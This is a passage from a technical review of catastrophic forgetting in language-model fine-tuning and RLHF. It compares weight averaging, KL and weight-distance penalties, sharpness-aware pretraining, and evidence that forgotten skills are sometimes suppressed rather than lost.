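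Merging at every step improved both measures in all three models, although the smallest model gained only 0.05 points on AlpacaEval. In further tests on that model, merging only every 5 to 200 steps lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and had less effect on the benchmarks. Interfering with training is therefore not always harmful. However, the study compared this optimizer only with KL penalties, LoRA, moving averages and similar methods, not with L2 or EWC.

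Averaging can also be used to make the reference model in RLHF instead of the final weights. In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) instruction-tuned the same model twice with different random seeds and averaged their weights to make a "model soup". They then ran PPO starting from one of the two models, with a KL penalty measured from the soup. Even before PPO, the soup's answers earned higher rewards than those of either model.

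In comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, SALSA beat ordinary PPO for three models on three benchmarks, with win rates of 50.7% to 57.2% when ties count as half. Some of these leads could be due to chance. For Llama 2 7B, SALSA won 29 comparisons, lost 21 and tied 110 on MT-Bench. Its 102 wins and 62 losses on the larger Arena-Hard test are stronger evidence. Ordinary PPO was also a weak baseline, with win rates of only 50.4% to 53.7% against the instruction-tuned model.

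The soup allowed a much weaker KL penalty. Chegini and colleagues used a starting coefficient of 0.01 with the soup and 0.2 with ordinary PPO, which produced gibberish at 0.01. Averaging two KL penalties, one from each instruction-tuned model in the soup, did no better than PPO, so averaging the weights seems to have been essential. But both models had learned the same task, and the study measured which answers the judge preferred, not whether the models kept older skills.

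*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* moves the reference differently, by blending the starting model's outputs with those of the current model. This gave more reward for a given KL divergence than a fixed reference on all three datasets. However, the comparison favors the blend because its divergence is measured partly from the current model, which is always close. The comparison also does not measure distance between weights.

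### When averaging fails

Averaging works only if the two models are compatible. Wortsman and colleagues note that when two networks start from different random weights, their average usually does no better than chance. Fine-tuning usually avoids this problem because it starts from the anchor, but a shared start does not guarantee that averaging will work. In the mathematics-to-law experiments by Kleiman and colleagues, an equal average recovered almost none of the lost mathematical ability.

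Lin and colleagues' proposition predicts no gain from averaging when two tasks have nothing in common, but in the law results the averaged model did far worse at mathematics than the anchor. The simplified classifier cannot represent this damage, because for unrelated tasks each half of the average leaves the other's predictions unchanged.

Even in image classification, averaging sometimes has drawbacks. With ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, an equal mixture scored 1.9 points lower on ImageNet than the fine-tuned model, although it did better on the other images. On a test of whether models recognize objects consistently across video frames, fine-tuning lowered CLIP's score from 95.8 to 66.5, and the equal mixture recovered most of that loss, scoring 89.7.

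Averaging may also add little to training that already protects old skills. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) proposes a gentler way to fine-tune CLIP and also tests it with WiSE-FT, but the combination did not always improve accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Averaging a penalized language model with its anchor could likewise help less than each method's separate results suggest.

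### Use by developers

Some of this research comes from companies that build language models. Alibaba's Qwen team developed the online merging optimizer, and most of SALSA's authors worked at Apple. Neither paper reports that a released model uses its method, so the papers are weak evidence about what developers do in practice.

Averaging does have one advantage for people outside those companies, which is that they can use it on a model somebody else has already finished. Lin and colleagues could improve the Zephyr models without repeating their alignment training, because the weights from before and after it were public. A penalty can't be used this way because it has to act during training.

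## Does distance in weight space predict what a model forgets?

Weight-space penalties are based on the assumption that a model forgets less if its weights move less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained many models without a penalty and compared several measures of how much each model changed with how much it forgot. Distance between weights predicted forgetting poorly, while the KL divergence between old and new outputs predicted it well.

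### A test with digits and clothing

The clearest results come from ParityMNIST, a task small enough to repeat under hundreds of settings. A network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different sets of output probabilities therefore give perfect accuracy, just as many texts can answer one question. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on 500 of these pictures and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothes.

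Some runs used supervised labels that were correct but arbitrary, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Others used GRPO and rewarded any digit of the right parity. The runs varied in learning rate, schedule and length, and gave about 500 results per method, including mid-run checkpoints. For each measure, the table shows the fraction of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains, where 1 is a perfect fit.

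| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, on the new task | 0.93 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities, on the new task | 0.56 |
| L2 change in hidden activations | 0.55 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 change in weights | 0.58 |
| L1 change in weights | 0.34 |

Forward KL averages over the old model's outputs, so it is large when training makes a previously likely output very unlikely. Reverse KL averages over the new model's outputs, as the usual penalty in RLHF does. Suppose the network gives each even digit a probability of 20% for a picture of a 4. Training on the label 0 might raise the probability of 0 to 96% and leave 1% for each of the other even digits. The forward KL is then about 2.1, although every answer was correct before and after training.

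Every figure in the table comes from ParityMNIST. There is none for plain L2 distance, the quantity that L2-SP penalizes.

The Fisher-weighted result is the most surprising. The Fisher values came from inputs of the old task, which should favor the method, and near the anchor the Fisher-weighted distance approximates the KL divergence on those inputs. If that approximation had held, the distance should have closely tracked the damage to clothing recognition. Many runs probably moved too far from the anchor for it to hold, since the highest learning rate was more than 300 times the lowest.

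The fits also appear to pool runs from different training methods. If supervised training causes more forgetting than GRPO at the same distance, distance could predict forgetting well within one method but poorly across the pooled runs. A developer who adds a penalty usually keeps the training method fixed, so the fit within each method would be more informative.

### Why equal distances do unequal damage

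Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise in the old loss after a change δ in the weights as

½ ‖δ‖² κ

where κ is the curvature of the old loss in the direction of the change. A plain distance penalty limits ‖δ‖ but not κ, so the same distance can do very different amounts of damage.

Some large changes to a network's weights have no effect on its outputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and both weights equal 1. Changing them to 2 and 0.5 moves the weights a distance of 1.12 and leaves every output the same. Raising both to 1.79 moves them the same distance but more than triples the outputs.

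The number of weights that changed is no better at predicting forgetting. Earlier work had suggested that reinforcement learning changes few weights and supervised training changes many. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to the bfloat16 number format, which rounds very small updates away. When they trained with 32-bit numbers instead, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.

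### Weaker evidence in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six other benchmarks. Forward KL predicted this forgetting with an R² of 0.71. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They give no R² for weight distance in language models, so the 0.71 is not comparable with the 0.34 or the 0.58.

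In these experiments, models trained using GRPO without a KL penalty kept almost all of their old skills, while models trained with supervision to the same new-task accuracy lost much more. The proposed explanation is that GRPO trains on answers from the current model. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 50%, another correct answer with probability 20%, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Discarding the wrong answers raises the probabilities of the two correct answers to 71% and 29%, at a reverse KL of 0.36 from the original model. A model that always gives the second answer is just as accurate, but its reverse KL is 1.61.

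The paper proves that, of all models that always answer correctly, the one obtained by discarding wrong answers has the smallest reverse KL. It extends this result to reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

*Retaining by Doing* found the same advantage for reinforcement learning. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a larger model's answers to MMLU questions raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. These results don't show that RLHF is harmless, because both studies used rewards that a program can check. GPT-3 lost much of its translation skill when it was trained using PPO with a learned reward model.

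The link between KL and forgetting was much looser in this study. Across all its models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, which means that a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. These are some of the individual results, with KL measured from the starting model and forgetting as the average drop on other tasks:

| Model | Trained on | Method | Forward KL | Drop, in points |
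|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Instruction following | Supervised, larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | Supervised, starting model's own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | Supervised, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

The two MMLU rows use the same model and task, yet the run with three times the KL forgot slightly less. Comparisons between tasks are even less reliable. KL was far higher on the arithmetic puzzles with every method, perhaps because the answers are longer, if the estimate is summed over tokens. The researchers also used only 100 examples for each estimate, which adds noise. KL may therefore be a useful guide within one task, but a given value does not correspond to a fixed amount of forgetting.

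### What unpenalized runs can't show

A weak correlation between distance and forgetting doesn't mean that a penalty on distance would fail. In this invented example, the old loss is 50 times the square of the change in weight A, and weight B has no effect on it:

| Run | Change in A | Change in B | Distance | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
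| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The runs whose weights moved farthest forgot least, but a penalty that halved both changes would still cut the damage in every run to a quarter. The correlation between distance and forgetting shows neither this benefit nor whether the penalty would hurt performance on the new task too much.

Conversely, KL can predict forgetting well even if a KL penalty does little to prevent it. The KL penalties in the earlier PPO experiments restored few of the old skills. In *Retaining by Doing*, removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The penalty may have had little effect because GRPO stays close to the starting model without it.

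Deliberately changing the KL is a stronger test of its effect on forgetting than comparing runs. For ParityMNIST, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would change the network's outputs least, then used them for supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did with GRPO. This supports a causal role for KL, at least on a small task where researchers can calculate the ideal labels. However, the experiment reduced KL by choosing different training labels, not by adding a penalty.

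### Fragile and robust pretrained weights

The curvature κ also depends on how the developer pretrained the model. Watts and colleagues compared AdamW with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favors weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation.

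They pretrained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code. At the same loss on code, the loss on pretraining text had risen by 0.5 in the AdamW model and by 0.1 in the SAM model. From their measurements, they attribute the SAM model's smaller rise to lower curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, not to a smaller change in the weights. Random noise of the same relative size also harmed the AdamW models more, and the gap was widest in the models with the most pretraining.

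A larger test used OLMo-2-1B, a model already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. Training it on a further 50 billion tokens with SAM instead of AdamW reduced forgetting after mathematics training by 31%. SAM did not reduce forgetting after training on texts about music.

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared AdamW with Muon, an optimizer that gives each weight matrix an update of equal size in all its main directions. Muon reached a lower pretraining loss at every data budget, but its models were more fragile. The researchers added random noise, scaled to the size of each weight matrix, to models with 30 to 600 million weights. In all 36 combinations of model size and data budget, the AdamW models could take more noise before their loss rose by a set amount, with a median of 1.4 times as much.

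So no single distance is safe for every model. By the formula above, a model with κ = 20 can move 0.1 before its old loss rises by 0.1, while one with κ = 5 can move 0.2. A penalty strength that worked for one pretrained model may be too weak or needlessly strong for another of the same size. Knowing κ still gives only a rough limit, because the quadratic formula usually overestimated the rise in old loss in Watts and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, especially at high learning rates.

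EWC did not remove the difference between optimizers. Li, Gai and colleagues fine-tuned their 60-million-parameter models with EWC at four strengths, using Fisher values from the same collection of web text as the pretraining data. The penalty reduced forgetting, but with enough pretraining data the AdamW models still had the better trade-off on all four fine-tuning datasets, apart from one reversal at the largest budget.

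### Suppressed or lost?

All these comparisons also depend on what counts as forgetting. As Harmon and colleagues warned, a model may answer wrongly because its knowledge is suppressed rather than lost. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, separated suppression from loss using an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several alternative expansions. They pretrained small language models on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half the rules.

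The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules. But when a deleted rule appeared in the input, they could still interpret it and predict what came next. This ability, and the internal representations behind it, lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps.

Suppression took time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the loss of representations took time proportional to 1/η². This scaling is what one would expect if a steady gradient suppresses the rules and random noise in the updates wears the representations away. Under Adam, a steady gradient moves a weight by about ηt in t steps, while random noise partly cancels and moves it by about η√t.

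The study also tested an L2 pull toward the pretrained weights, applied separately from Adam. The pull hardly changed the suppression, which required only a small change in the weights, but it limited the later drift, and a strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run. This is direct evidence that limiting distance can prevent one kind of forgetting, even when the model's behavior looks much the same. Ordinary weight decay had the opposite effect and, when strong, destroyed the representations sooner. The damage took about 1/(ηλ) steps, which at the usual settings is far longer than a fine-tuning run.

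Here the fine-tuning was meant to remove the deleted rules. A penalty that preserves useful skills in alignment training might also preserve the representations behind unwanted behavior, which could make that behavior easier to bring back.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small model pretrained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French, but a little bilingual training at that stage brought French back immediately. From about step 100, its representations of French began to deteriorate, and relearning became much slower. Many real fine-tuning runs last far longer than 100 steps, so we can't assume that forgotten skills are merely suppressed. The timing could be very different in a large model or with a lower learning rate.

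Shenfeld and colleagues found signs of deeper change in Qwen too. They compared how the original and trained models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, on a scale where 1 means the paragraphs keep the same neighbors. At similar accuracy on the new task, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Most trade-off curves plot old skills as a benchmark score, which doesn't distinguish suppression from lasting loss. Suppose two models both fall from 80 to 60 on a translation test. After 50 steps of training on translations, the first returns to 79 and the second reaches only 63. The usual plot would place them at the same height, although the first needs much less retraining to recover. If a penalty produced the first model and training without it produced the second, the plot would show no benefit from the penalty.

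A second curve, measured after a short and equal amount of retraining on the old task, would show the difference. Testing with worked examples in the prompt takes less compute, and such prompts restored GPT-3's score on DROP after instruction tuning without retraining. The original curve still matters because a skill that ordinary prompts no longer bring out is of little use to most people.

The length of the run also matters, because if representations degrade slowly, a short experiment may end before there is much damage for a penalty to prevent. Lin and colleagues' comparison, like most of the others, used benchmark scores to measure old skills and did not test how quickly the models could relearn them. Averaging could therefore have the better curve on those scores even if a penalty preserved more of what a model needs to recover a skill.
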